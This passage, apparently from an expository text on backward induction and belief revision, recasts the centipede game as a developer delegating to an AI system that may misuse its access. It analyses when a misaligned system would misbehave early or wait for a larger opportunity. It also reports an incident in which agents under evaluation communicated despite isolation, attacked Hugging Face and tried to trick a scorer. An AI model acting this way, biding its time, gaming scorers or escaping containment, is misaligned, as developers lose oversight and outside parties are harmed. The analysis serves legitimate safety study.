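- Roughly, a player that violates backward-induction rationality counts as irrational.
- A player whose strategy leads to higher payoffs counts as rational.
- Once a player counts as irrational, the rule permits more predictions about what it will do next than it did at the start, wherever that is possible.

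The delegation game roughly illustrates how these demands conflict. Suppose the rule tells the developer to stop at 1. A developer that goes on is then irrational, so the rule has to allow that it might also go on at 3. That makes it reasonable for the AI system to hand the work back at 2. But if the system does so, the developer can get a payoff of 3 instead of 1, so going on at 1 has to count as rational. Suppose instead that the rule permits going on at 1. Then the developer has done nothing irrational when play reaches 2, and the system should expect it to stop at 3. The system therefore takes at 2, the developer gets a payoff of 0, and going on at 1 was a mistake.

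A defender of backward induction can avoid the problem by rejecting the fourth demand, which means making the same predictions about a player before and after it has behaved irrationally, as subgame perfection does. So the problem is "insoluble" only for someone who finds all four demands compelling. The fourth seems to me the most open to question, since one bad move at 1 may be weak evidence of what the developer will do at 3.

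Cristina Bicchieri argued, also in 1989, that a theory of the game that works when the players know just enough of it can become inconsistent when they know more. Backward induction needs only forward knowledge of rationality, so the AI system at 2 doesn't have to know whether the developer foresaw at 1 how it would reason. If it doesn't know, it can explain the developer's move as a failure to foresee its reasoning, and it can take without giving up anything it knew. But if the system also knows that the developer is rational at 1 and did foresee its reasoning, it no longer has that explanation, and what it knows implies that play never reaches 2. Bicchieri therefore rejects the premise that the knowledge is common.

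Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden's example is the prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Backward induction, which reasons from the last round to the first, implies that rational players always defect. Pettit and Sugden grant that the players have a common belief in rationality at the start, but deny that the players are entitled to assume this belief will survive whatever they do. If cooperating in the first round is irrational, as the argument is supposed to prove, then a player who cooperates destroys the common belief, and the other player's later moves no longer follow from it. A player choosing a first move therefore can't take the later defections for granted.

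In *Backward induction in games*, Rabinowicz (2000) summarises the critics' charge that the assumptions behind backward induction are "quite implausible, if not incoherent". Implausibility and incoherence are different complaints. Reny's theorem supports the charge of incoherence, but only against common belief in rationality at every relevant point. Pettit and Sugden argue that the players have no right to an assumption, which would be a problem even if it were consistent.

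### Versions of the argument that survive

Aumann's theorem concerns only what the players know at the start, so their common knowledge of rationality doesn't have to continue to hold if the developer goes on. Aumann answers the charge of incoherence by saying that a false supposition is not a contradiction. Asking what would happen if the developer went on means supposing something false, as anyone does when they compare the option they will choose with the one they won't.

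In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul give a general version of this defence. They argue that several paradoxes of rationality arise from the same error of expecting assumptions about a player's behaviour to hold even while that player considers breaking them. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the two players are in identical positions, so we can predict that they will act alike. It doesn't follow that if one cooperated, the other would too. They admit that the error is harder to see in backward induction, where another player observes the deviation.

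That observation limits the defence. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note that a model of Aumann's kind may contain no state in which play reaches a given decision point, even though each player has definite beliefs about what would happen there. Such a model is consistent, and Reny's theorem doesn't apply to it, but it doesn't describe an AI system learning that the developer has continued.

Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, accepts that it seems unreasonable to expect players to stay rational, and confident in each other's rationality, no matter how much irrational play has occurred. He defends backward induction for what he calls BI-terminating games, in which the backward-induction choice at every decision point ends the game. The delegation game is one of these. Broome and Rabinowicz rebuild the argument for the centipede game from the weaker premises that rationality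 is common belief at the beginning and remains so as long as nobody makes an irrational move.

Their premises apply to the delegation game as follows. Suppose that going on at 1 were rational. The common belief would then still hold at 2. If handing the work back at 2 were also rational, the belief would last until 3, where the developer would expect the AI system to take at 4 and would therefore stop. The system would then get 1, but it could have gotten 2 by taking at 2, so handing back is not rational and the system takes. The developer can foresee this at 1. Going on would give it 0, while stopping would give it 1, so going on is not rational either.

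No step in this argument relies on a belief surviving an irrational move, so Reny's theorem does not undermine it. But the argument depends heavily on the second premise, which rules out the earlier example in which the developer goes on for good reasons and the surprised AI system plans to hand the work back. The system sees only that the developer went on, and it has to judge from that move alone whether to keep its confidence. Critics who think any surprise could shake that confidence will deny the second premise.

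The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not BI-terminating, because no choice in it ends the game early, so Pettit and Sugden's own example needs a different answer. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) offers one without the assumption they attack. The players need not believe they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they don't believe they will be irrational. According to the paper, a decision justifies a presumption that the player can later withdraw, and this is enough for two initially rational players to decide always to defect. This argument does not help once a surprising move has convinced one player that the other is irrational.

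J. Howard Sobel, whom Rabinowicz lists with Aumann among the defenders of backward induction, argued for it more directly in 1993. He thought the critics had avoided the paradox by reading the assumptions as claims about what the players will in fact do and believe. He proposed reading them as claims about what the players would do and believe in any round, even after moves that nobody will make. On this reading, the players would defect in the next round even if they had cooperated until then, so the backward argument works. Sobel therefore affirms the premise that Pettit and Sugden deny. He also stressed that the conclusion has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

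Whether such a premise is consistent depends on what the players are assumed to believe about moves already made. Asheim (1999), in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, explains that a rational player in Reny's sense chooses well at every point that its own strategy allows play to reach. An AI system that believes at decision point 2 that the developer is rational in this sense must therefore believe that going on at point 1 was a good choice. Asheim makes a weaker assumption, that at each decision point a player believes the other will choose rationally from there on. He also requires caution, meaning that each player takes every strategy of the other into account, however unlikely it seems.

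Asheim proves that in any two-player game with perfect information and no ties, both players can have beliefs of this kind and be certain at every level that they do. The backward-induction outcome follows. The players are certain of how they think, which nobody observes, so no move can refute it. He can't add certainty that the players are actually rational, because a cautious player never rules out an irrational choice. Unlike Reny, he doesn't assume that confidence in a player extends to its past moves. The AI system at 2 can regard the developer's last move as a mistake, but it must still believe that the developer will choose correctly at 3.

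## What players may infer from an unexpected move

Under Asheim's condition, an AI system that sees the developer go on at 1 must still expect a sound choice at 3. Ben-Porath does not require this, because he assumes only that rationality is common certainty when the game starts. A player that then sees a move to which it had given probability 0 may adopt any new belief that fits the moves so far. His theorem about what can happen in this case is a useful baseline for the stricter rules that other theorists have proposed.

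### Common certainty at the start only

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. It weakly dominates the other if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. Ben-Porath proves that in a game with perfect information and no ties, common certainty of rationality at the start allows exactly the outcomes that remain after two steps. The first step is a single round of deleting every weakly dominated strategy. The second is deleting strictly dominated strategies repeatedly until none remain.

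These are the payoffs in the delegation game for each pair of reduced strategies, with the developer's payoff first:

| Developer's plan | AI system takes at 2 | AI system hands back, then takes at 4 | AI system hands back both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Go on, stop at 3 | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Go on twice | (0, 2) | (2, 4) | (5, 3) |

Deleting weakly dominated plans removes only the last column, handing back both times. That plan does as well as taking at 4 against two of the developer's plans, but it gets 3 instead of 4 against a developer that goes on twice.

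With that column gone, the developer has no reason to go on twice, because a mixture of its other plans strictly dominates doing so. A developer that stops at 1 with probability one quarter, and otherwise goes on and stops at 3, averages 0.25 against an AI system that takes at 2 and 2.5 against one that hands back. Going on twice gets 0 and 2. No single plan strictly dominates going on twice, because "go on, stop at 3" also gets 0 if the system takes at 2. The procedure ends after this deletion, and the possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1).

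The limit of one weak deletion matters because a second would remove "hand back, then take at 4". That strategy now gets 1 against a developer that stops at 3, where taking at 2 gets 2, and it does no better than taking at 2 against a developer that stops at 1. After the second deletion, the developer would expect the AI system to take at 2, and would stop. In this game, the whole dispute about backward induction is over this second deletion, which makes sense only if the AI system, having just seen the developer go on, is still sure that the developer will stop at 3.

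Ben-Porath can justify the first deletion of weakly dominated strategies without any such assumption, because he shows that a strategy is weakly dominated exactly when no beliefs would make it rational at every decision point it allows play to reach. The later deletions depend on what each player is certain of at the start, and an unexpected move may overturn that certainty. He also notes that Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg had already reached the same set of outcomes by assuming that each player is slightly unsure of the others' payoffs.

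Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the one-third thresholds worked out earlier. A player goes on at 1 or 2 only if it believes the chance that the other will go on at the next move is more than one-third.

Ben-Porath gives an example with several possible types of each player. With the numbers adjusted to the delegation game, it looks like this:

| Type | Plan | Belief at the start | Belief at 2 |
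|---|---|---|---|
| Bold developer | Go on, stop at 3 | 60% that the AI system is steady, 40% that it is impressionable | |
| Careful developer | Stop at 1 | 90% that the AI system is steady, 10% that it is impressionable | |
| Steady AI system | Take at 2 | The developer is bold | The developer is bold |
| Impressionable AI system | Hand back, take at 4 | The developer is careful | The developer is irrational, and as likely to go on at 3 as to stop |

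Every type does what is best given its beliefs. The bold developer expects 1.2 from going on and the careful one expects 0.3, while stopping gives either of them 1. The impressionable system expects 2.5 from handing back, compared with 2 for taking. At the start, each type is also certain that the other player is one of these rational types, so there is common certainty of rationality whichever two types meet.

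If a bold developer meets a steady system, the outcome is (0, 2), and the developer has lost a reasonable gamble. If it meets an impressionable system, the outcome is (3, 1), because the system thinks the developer is irrational and hands back the work, even though the developer is playing very well against it. If the developer is careful, the outcome is (1, 0) with either system.

The bold developer's gamble depends on the chance that its move will surprise the AI system. Ben-Porath shows that in his four-move game, the first player stops at once if rationality is common certainty at the start and the first player is certain that the second gave the first player's actual move positive probability. An AI system that had given any probability to the developer going on would not need new beliefs at 2. It would only discard the possibilities that the move excluded, and would remain certain that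 the developer was rational. It would therefore take at 2, because it would expect the developer to stop at 3.

A second theorem generalises this. If players also have common certainty that nobody gives probability 0 to the truth, and about which possibilities each player has excluded, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome, though not always the one that backward induction picks. Ben-Porath defends these extra conditions by assuming that players exclude a possibility only on compelling evidence. Under that standard, an AI system would rarely be certain that a developer will stop.

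### Four rules for revising beliefs

Ben-Porath describes three theories that a surprised second player might adopt. For the AI system at 2, they are:

- The developer is irrational and will choose at random at 3.
- The developer is rational but thinks the AI system chooses at random.
- The developer is rational and knows that the AI system is, but expects the system to conclude that the developer chooses at random.

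If the developer is choosing at random, or thinks the AI system is, the system does better to hand the work back, since it has a good chance of reaching move 4. If the developer is bluffing, the system should take, because a bluffer will stop at move 3. All three theories explain the unexpected move by irrationality somewhere, even if only in what one player thinks another believes. They must, because Reny showed that common certainty of rationality cannot survive at move 2. Ben-Porath thinks that without this common certainty, it is hard to argue that one of these theories is clearly more plausible than the others.

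Other theorists do rank them. The best-known ranking is that a player should go on believing in the other's rationality for as long as any rational explanation exists. Battigalli and Siniscalchi called this strong belief in 2002. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, had already described the players as holding a list of hypotheses from weak to strong. Each player uses the strongest hypothesis that fits what it has seen. For the AI system in the delegation game, the list is:

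| Hypothesis about the developer | Plans that fit it |
|---|---|
| It is rational, given some beliefs | Stop at 1; go on, stop at 3; go on twice |
| It also expects a rational AI system, which would take at 4 | Stop at 1; go on, stop at 3 |
| It also foresees that the AI system will therefore take at 2 | Stop at 1 |

When the developer goes on, the AI system has to give up the strongest hypothesis and adopt the next strongest, under which the developer plans to stop at 3. The system therefore takes. In effect, it concludes that it is facing the bold developer, who understands the game but overestimates the chance that the system will hand the work back. A developer that foresees this stops at 1.

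Falling back one level at a time avoids the contradiction that Reny found, because the system gives up only what the move has refuted. Battigalli proves that this rule leads to the backward-induction outcome in games with perfect information and no relevant ties. He also asks whether, under this rule, a player might see that it can gain by pretending to be irrational. The list of hypotheses excludes such manipulation by assumption, so the theory, in his word, "sterilizes" the problem.

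Andrés Perea and Antonio Penta independently developed solutions that use a different rule. At every decision point, a player believes that the others will be rational from then on, whatever they have done so far. Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, summarises Perea's condition as common belief in future rationality. Under this rule, the AI system at 2 believes that the developer will be rational at 3 and will expect it to take at 4. It therefore expects the developer to stop at 3, and takes, without needing to explain why the developer went on.

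Bonanno reaches the same prediction with simpler models. They specify only what each player believes when it actually has to move, including what it expects to follow from each of its options. They leave out strategies and beliefs about what a player would think at points that play never reaches. A developer stops at 1 if it believes that later movers are rational and that they will believe this too, so the model needs no further assumptions about an AI system that never gets to choose.

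Under the last rule, players attribute an unexpected move to a slip. Reinhard Selten introduced this idea, known as the trembling hand, in 1975, in which a player decides correctly but has a small chance of making the wrong move. Ben-Porath's third theorem applies the idea to beliefs. If the players are commonly certain at the start that every outcome is possible and that the chance of a slip at any later decision point is always below some small number $\varepsilon$, they plan exactly as backward induction prescribes. Because every move has positive probability, they treat a move that would otherwise refute common certainty of rationality as a slip, and so keep that certainty.

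The proof also shows how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. If $k$ is the largest number of moves, $R$ the largest difference between two payoffs of the same player and $r$ the smallest, it is enough for $\varepsilon$ to be below the solution of

$$[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k]\,R=(1-\varepsilon)^k\,r.$$

In the delegation game $k=4$, $R=5$ and $r=1$, which gives a limit of about 4.5%. This limit is cautious, because the AI system at 2 takes whenever it thinks the chance of the developer going on at 3 is less than one third. But the limit has to hold after a slip as well as before it. Ben-Porath lets a player suspect that slips come in clusters, provided the chance of another one stays below $\varepsilon$, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that thinks a developer who slips once will probably slip again.

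*Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) separates what a player plans from what it does. Most models assume that each player is right about its own behaviour, so they cannot represent an AI system that believes the developer planned to stop but went on. In Battigalli and De Vito's model, the common belief is only about how players reason. It holds that each player plans optimally and expects the others to follow their plans from now on, whether or not they have done so before. As with Asheim's condition, no move can refute this belief, so it can hold at every decision point. When it does, the players plan as backward induction prescribes, and if they also follow their plans, they reach the outcome that backward induction predicts.

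The model also states exactly what the surprised player thinks has gone wrong: the other player failed to follow its plan. Battigalli and De Vito contrast this with strong belief, under which the surprised player looks for an unexpected plan that the other is carrying out. The two readings lead to the same choice in the delegation game:

| Rule | How the AI system at 2 explains the developer's move | What it does at 2 | Outcomes the rule allows |
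|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | In any way that fits the move | Takes or hands back | (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) |
| Strong belief | As part of a rational plan to stop at 3 | Takes | (1, 0) |
| Future rationality | It needs no explanation | Takes | (1, 0) |
| Accidental error | As a slip that is unlikely to recur | Takes | (1, 0), unless someone slips |

The agreement of the last three rules is reassuring for backward induction, but it doesn't extend to all games. Suppose the developer can stop and get 2, or grant access. If it grants access, it and the AI system each choose between work plans A and B without seeing the other's choice. If both choose A, the developer gets 1 and the system gets 3. If both choose B, the developer gets 3 and the system gets 1. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

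A rational developer would never grant access in order to choose A, since it could have had 2 by stopping. Under strong belief, the AI system therefore infers that the developer will choose B, and chooses B too. A developer that foresees this grants access and gets 3. Under future rationality, the system need not infer anything from the grant of access. It may treat the grant as a mistake and expect the developer to choose A, which is sensible if the developer expects the system to choose A.

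*Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) shows that strong belief, and so what a player can infer from a surprising move, depends on what the players take for granted beforehand. Its main example has the same structure as this game. Suppose everyone relies on a convention that the AI system always chooses A. A rational developer would then stop and take its payoff of 2. If the developer grants access anyway, the system can find no rational explanation that fits the convention, so it has no reason to infer B and may still choose A.

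### Early misbehaviour as evidence about goals

So far the AI system has been the surprised player, but a developer faces the same problem when an AI system misbehaves at a stage where misbehaviour gains it little and is easy to notice. The developer might be relieved, reasoning that a rational system with bad goals would behave well until it could succeed, because getting caught early would take away the later opportunity. On this reasoning, a system that did not wait must be incompetent, and its misbehaviour is no evidence of bad goals.

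The argument needs at least these premises:

- The system is rational.
- A later, larger misuse of its access would serve its goals better than an early one.
- It thinks it has a good enough chance of getting the later opportunity if it behaves well now.
- It expects the developer to notice early misuse and to respond by withdrawing access.
- It has the same view of the game as the developer, including what the moves are and what they lead to.

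In the delegation game, the AI system is rational and would gain more by taking at 4 than at 2. But under backward induction it takes at 2, because it expects the developer to stop at 3. So a rational system can misbehave early because it expects little trust later.

The delegation game makes early misuse unusually attractive, since taking at 2 always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $s$ and that a failed attempt leaves the system with 0. If $p$ is the chance it gives to the developer going on at 3, taking is worth $2s$ and waiting is worth $1+3p$, so the system takes early if

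$$2s>1+3p.$$

At $s=0.8$, the system takes if it thinks the developer has less than a 20% chance of going on. At $s=0.5$ or below, it never takes. This supports the argument in the case of attempts that are likely to fail, but only if good behaviour is worth something in itself. If the system would get 0 instead of 1 when the developer stops at 3, perhaps because it expects to be retrained however it behaves, waiting is worth only $4p$. Even an attempt with a 10% chance of success is then rational if the system thinks the developer has less than a 5% chance of going on.

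If the premises jointly imply that the system will wait, and it does not wait, at least one premise is false, but the observation doesn't show which. The argument's conclusion is that the premise of rationality is false, much as the impressionable AI system concludes when the developer continues, but several other premises could be false instead.

An AI system that misbehaves when the developer expected it to wait may have planned to wait and made an error. The error would explain the timing of the misbehaviour, but the plan might still have been a bad one. The system may instead have different goals from those the developer feared, such as a high score on the current task, which waiting would not help it achieve. It may doubt that the developer will trust it later or is paying attention. It may also have a different view of the game, and think that nobody can see what it is doing, that this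 is its last move, or that the rules reward something they don't.

Even if early misbehaviour did prove incompetence, it could still be evidence of bad goals. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten has bad goals and that half the systems of either kind are clumsy. Competent systems never misbehave early. Clumsy ones do so 20% of the time if their goals are bad and 2% of the time if their goals are harmless. Every system the developer catches is then clumsy, but the chance that it has bad goals has risen from 10% to about 53%. The developer's relief is justified only if clumsy systems with harmless goals misbehave early about as often as clumsy systems with bad ones.

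Developers who act on this argument also weaken its premise that a system expects to lose its access after early misuse. If a developer excuses early misuse as incompetence, the system keeps its access, and a rational system that foresees this has less reason to wait. It might even gain by looking incompetent, which is the manipulation that Battigalli's theory leaves out.

The unrestricted rule lets the developer adopt any belief that fits the misbehaviour, so it doesn't determine a response. The other three rules lead to different responses. If the developer treats the misbehaviour as a slip, it carries on as before. If it believes in future rationality, it prepares for the system to optimise at its next move, however it explains the last one. Under strong belief, it looks for beliefs that would have made the misbehaviour a sensible choice for the system. The theorems behind these rules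 take the payoffs as known, so any surprise must come from a player's reasoning, beliefs or execution. A real developer is usually much less sure of the system's goals, so goals are among the first things it should reconsider.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. The main evidence about their motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written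 reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Helping other agents was a motive for 21. An agent could have several motives, but for around 60% the scorer seemed to be the main one.

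The agents were wrong about the scorer. They spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that OpenAI was not running, and METR concluded that they could have obtained perfect scores with answers they already had. This fits the explanation that the system has a different view of the game. It also shows why "incompetent" is too coarse a word, since the agents organised hundreds of participants over several days while being badly mistaken about what would earn them a pass.

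A slip in execution is a much poorer explanation. The agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, and some questioned whether this was ethical. One declined to take part, but METR found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

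The written reasoning also doesn't show agents waiting for a larger reward. An agent that wants to pass its present task has no reason to wait, so the premise about later opportunities doesn't hold for it. Wanting to pass doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, however, since some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR did not investigate this.

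The agents also seem to have paid little attention to how people would respond. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. In a search of all the transcripts, it found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none alerted one. The argument from early misbehaviour assumes a system that calculates how its developer will react, but most of these agents appear to have been calculating how a scorer would react.

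The numbers make these conclusions look more secure than they are. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read them, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced its choice.

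METR's investigation also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The transcripts don't show whether an agent that will attack an outside company to pass a test has no further ambitions or has a general readiness to ignore limits that would take other forms if more were at stake.

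One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator may have helped it do so. The two views are compatible, because a system with no hidden long-term plan can still be dangerous if it pursues a short-term goal in this way.

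Some evidence weighs against treating the incident as an isolated error. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that number without knowing how many agents ran without incident. But the accidental-error rule applies only if the chance of another lapse is very small after the first, and a developer would need evidence before assuming that.

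Experiments could distinguish between the explanations better than transcripts can. If investigators told the same agents how the scorer really worked and the agents then left outside companies alone, that would suggest that their mistaken view of the game was a large part of the cause. If the agents behaved differently when they expected a person to read their transcripts, that would suggest that they take the developer's reaction into account. METR could not run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

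## How small doubts about rationality change play

In the surprises discussed so far, a player gave a move probability 0 and then saw it happen. A player that starts with a small doubt about the other's rationality can attribute such a move to irrationality. But the doubt also changes how optimisers play, often by much more than its size suggests, because an optimiser that knows about the doubt can exploit it.

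### A developer that might always continue

Suppose the developer in the delegation game is an ordinary optimiser with probability 95% and committed with probability 5%. A committed developer goes on at every move, whatever happens. Only the developer knows which type it is, and everything else, including the 5%, is common knowledge.

As before, the AI system takes at move 4 and an ordinary developer stops at move 3. The system therefore does better to hand the work back at move 2 if it puts the probability that the developer is committed above one third, the threshold worked out earlier.

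An ordinary developer can't always stop at 1 in equilibrium. If it did, only a committed developer would reach 2, so the AI system would hand the work back, and an ordinary developer could get 3 by going on. It can't always go on either, because the system would then learn nothing from its move, would still give commitment a probability of 5%, and would take. So the ordinary developer must go on with some probability $x$ between 0 and 1.

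A player randomises only if its options are worth the same to it. For the developer this requires the AI system to randomise too, and the system does so only if it gives commitment a probability of exactly one third at 2. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95x}=\frac13,\qquad x=\frac{2(0.05)}{0.95}\approx 10.5\%.$$

Play then reaches 2 with probability $0.05+0.95x=15\%$. If the AI system hands the work back with probability $y$, an ordinary developer expects $3y$ from continuing and 1 from stopping, so indifference requires $y=1/3$.

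A 5% chance that the developer is committed leads to a 15% chance that the developer goes on. In this short game, an ordinary developer gains nothing on average, because going on and stopping have the same expected payoff.

Smaller doubts are enough to change play in a longer game. If the game has two more moves on the same pattern, the payoffs are (5, 3) if the developer stops at move 5, (4, 6) if the AI system takes at move 6 and (7, 5) if it hands control back. The calculation above now applies from move 3 onwards, so the developer goes on at move 3 with three times the probability that the system assigns to commitment at move 2. The system needs the developer to go on with probability one third, so its threshold at move 2 falls to one ninth. Each further pair of moves divides the threshold by three again.

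| Moves in the game | Probability of commitment needed at 2 | Ordinary developer goes on at 1 | Play reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 10.5% | 15% |
| 6 | 1/9 | 42% | 45% |
| 8 | 1/27 | 100% | 100% |

With eight moves, the threshold is 3.7%. The initial doubt exceeds this, so an ordinary developer always continues. In any longer game of this kind, both players continue until six moves are left. With a hundred moves, an ordinary developer expects a payoff of 95, compared with 1 under backward induction. In a game that long, even a doubt of 1 in $10^{23}$ would be enough for it to continue at the first move with certainty.

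A small enough doubt has almost no effect on the outcome of a game with a fixed number of moves, but any fixed doubt changes the outcome almost completely if the game is long enough. Aumann saw a sharp break between common knowledge of rationality and anything slightly weaker, while Binmore denies that there is one. In the four-move game, the developer's chance of going on shrinks smoothly to zero as the doubt does, which supports Binmore's view. But the AI system's chance of handing the work back stays at one third however small the doubt becomes. In the limit, the developer stops, and the system would still hand the work back a third of the time if it got the chance. That is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, though not the one reached by backward induction. Binmore defends an equilibrium of this form in a three-move centipede game and argues that common knowledge of rationality gives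 no reason to reject it.

The effect of a doubt also depends on which player it is about. Suppose the developer is certainly ordinary, but there is a 5% chance that the AI system always hands back. An ordinary system will then sometimes hand the work back at move 2, to pass for the other kind, and take later. In the four-move game, the developer expects to get the work back only 15% of the time, so it still stops at move 1. In the six-move game, it expects this 45% of the time, so it goes on. Getting the work back is then only weak evidence about the system, because an ordinary system also has a reason to hand it back. The chance that the system is the kind that always does so rises only from 5% to 11%.

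### Reputation in repeated games

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson worked out this reasoning in 1982 for the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where backward induction implies that both players defect in every round. They assumed a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects then has an upper limit. The limit depends on the size of that chance but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in most rounds.

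A small chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat matters more in a longer game. Suppose each player gets 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. One player thinks there is a 5% chance that its opponent plays tit-for-tat and otherwise expects constant defection. It could defect throughout, or it could cooperate until the opponent defects or the last round arrives, then defect. In a game of $n$ rounds, trying cooperation loses it 1 point against a constant defector and gains it $2n-2$ points against tit-for-tat. The player should therefore try cooperation if the game has at least eleven rounds. An ordinary opponent that foresees this has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat until near the end, since defecting early would reveal that it isn't playing tit-for-tat.

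Selten's chain-store game (1978) has the same structure, with threats in place of cooperation. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. A competitor that stays out gets 1, and the store gets 5. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market, which gives both 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0. A price war in the last town would deter no one, so the store shares there. By backward induction, every competitor enters and the store shares every market, for a total of 40. Selten still found it more convincing that the store would fight early entrants to deter the rest. He concluded that people do not decide by game-theoretic reasoning alone.

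Kreps and Wilson showed in 1982 that optimisers would also fight if competitors had a slight doubt about the store. In the last town, a competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above 1 in 2. Each additional remaining town halves the probability of a warlike store needed to keep a competitor out, because an ordinary store has more reason to fight when it has more competitors to deter. With five towns left, that probability is 1 in 32. If there is a 5% chance that the store prefers price wars, the first 16 competitors therefore stay out, and an ordinary store expects 88 instead of 40.

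These results depend on which kind of irrationality the players suspect. If the 5% of unusual developers always stopped instead of always going on, play in the delegation game would not change. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a small doubt of the right kind can support almost any outcome of a long repeated game, as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone. A reputation model therefore predicts very little until its author specifies what the players suspect and why.

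### Long chains of knowledge that stop short

Both players can be optimisers, and know it, and still go on because of a doubt further up the chain. Aumann argued in a 1992 paper on irrationality that the smallest departure from common knowledge of rationality can lead rational players in a centipede game to stay in until quite late. The earlier example of the test and its confirmation can illustrate how. Let a non-optimising AI system be one that always hands back, and give the four states these probabilities:

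| State | Probability | What has happened | Outcome of the delegation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | The AI system is not an optimiser | (5, 3) |
| B | 15% | It is an optimiser, but the test result gets lost | (2, 4) |
| C | 27% | The result arrives, but the confirmation gets lost | (3, 1) |
| D | 50% | The result and the confirmation both arrive | (0, 2) |

A developer without a test result can't tell A from B and gives A a probability of about 35%, so it would go on at 3. An optimising system without a confirmation can't tell B from C and gives B about 36%, which is enough for it to hand the work back at 2 because the developer might go on. A developer with the test result can't tell C from D and gives C about 35%, so it goes on at 1.

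The developer therefore goes on at 1 in all four states. In D, the developer goes on and gets 0, even though both players know that both know the system is an optimiser. An 8% chance that the system is not an optimiser changes the first move even in a state where neither player doubts that it is one.

In Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game (1989), two players want to take a risky action together, but only when conditions are right, and only one of them learns whether they are. Their computers then send confirmations back and forth until one gets lost, though each message has only a tiny chance of getting lost. The players could act together if the conditions were common knowledge, but Rubinstein proved that with the e-mails they never do, however many messages arrive. A player waiting for a reply has to consider it slightly more likely that its own message got lost than that the reply did. Because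 a player that received no messages won't take the risk, a player that received one won't either, nor will a player that received two, and so on.

Doubt leads to caution in the e-mail game and to risk-taking in the delegation game, so it does not generally make players more trusting. Its effect also depends on how a player handles it. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a player that has no reliable knowledge of the other's rationality and compares only the worst payoffs its choices could lead to. Such a developer would stop at 1, because continuing could leave it with 0.

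### Experiments with people

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first well-known centipede experiment in 1992. Students played for money in games of four or six moves. The first player started with piles of 40 and 10 cents and could either take the larger one or pass both to the other player, which doubled them. The first player took the larger pile immediately in only 37 of 662 games, and in 23 games nobody ever took it. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted a reputation model to the results, which required about 5% of players to be altruists who always pass. The other players in the model know that altruists exist and optimise, apart from some errors.

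Later researchers explained similar data without reputation, using models of players who make mistakes or think only a few steps ahead, so a good fit does not show that the students reasoned this way. Eva Krockow, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford reviewed the experiments of 1992 to 2016 and found the same general pattern, with players usually passing several times but seldom to the end. When the three researchers had players think aloud, some passed because they liked taking action or wanted to complete the game. Players who passed often also tended to be slightly more altruistic in other tasks.

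Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2009) tested the role of beliefs more directly by varying the opponent in a six-move laboratory game. Students stopped at the first move in about 3% of games against other students and about 30% of games against chess players. Chess players stopped at the first move in roughly 37% of games against students and 72% against each other. In a separate experiment at chess tournaments, every grandmaster who moved first stopped immediately. The students presumably had the same goals and abilities against both kinds of opponent, so the tenfold difference in how often they stopped is good evidence that they were responding to what they thought of the opponent.

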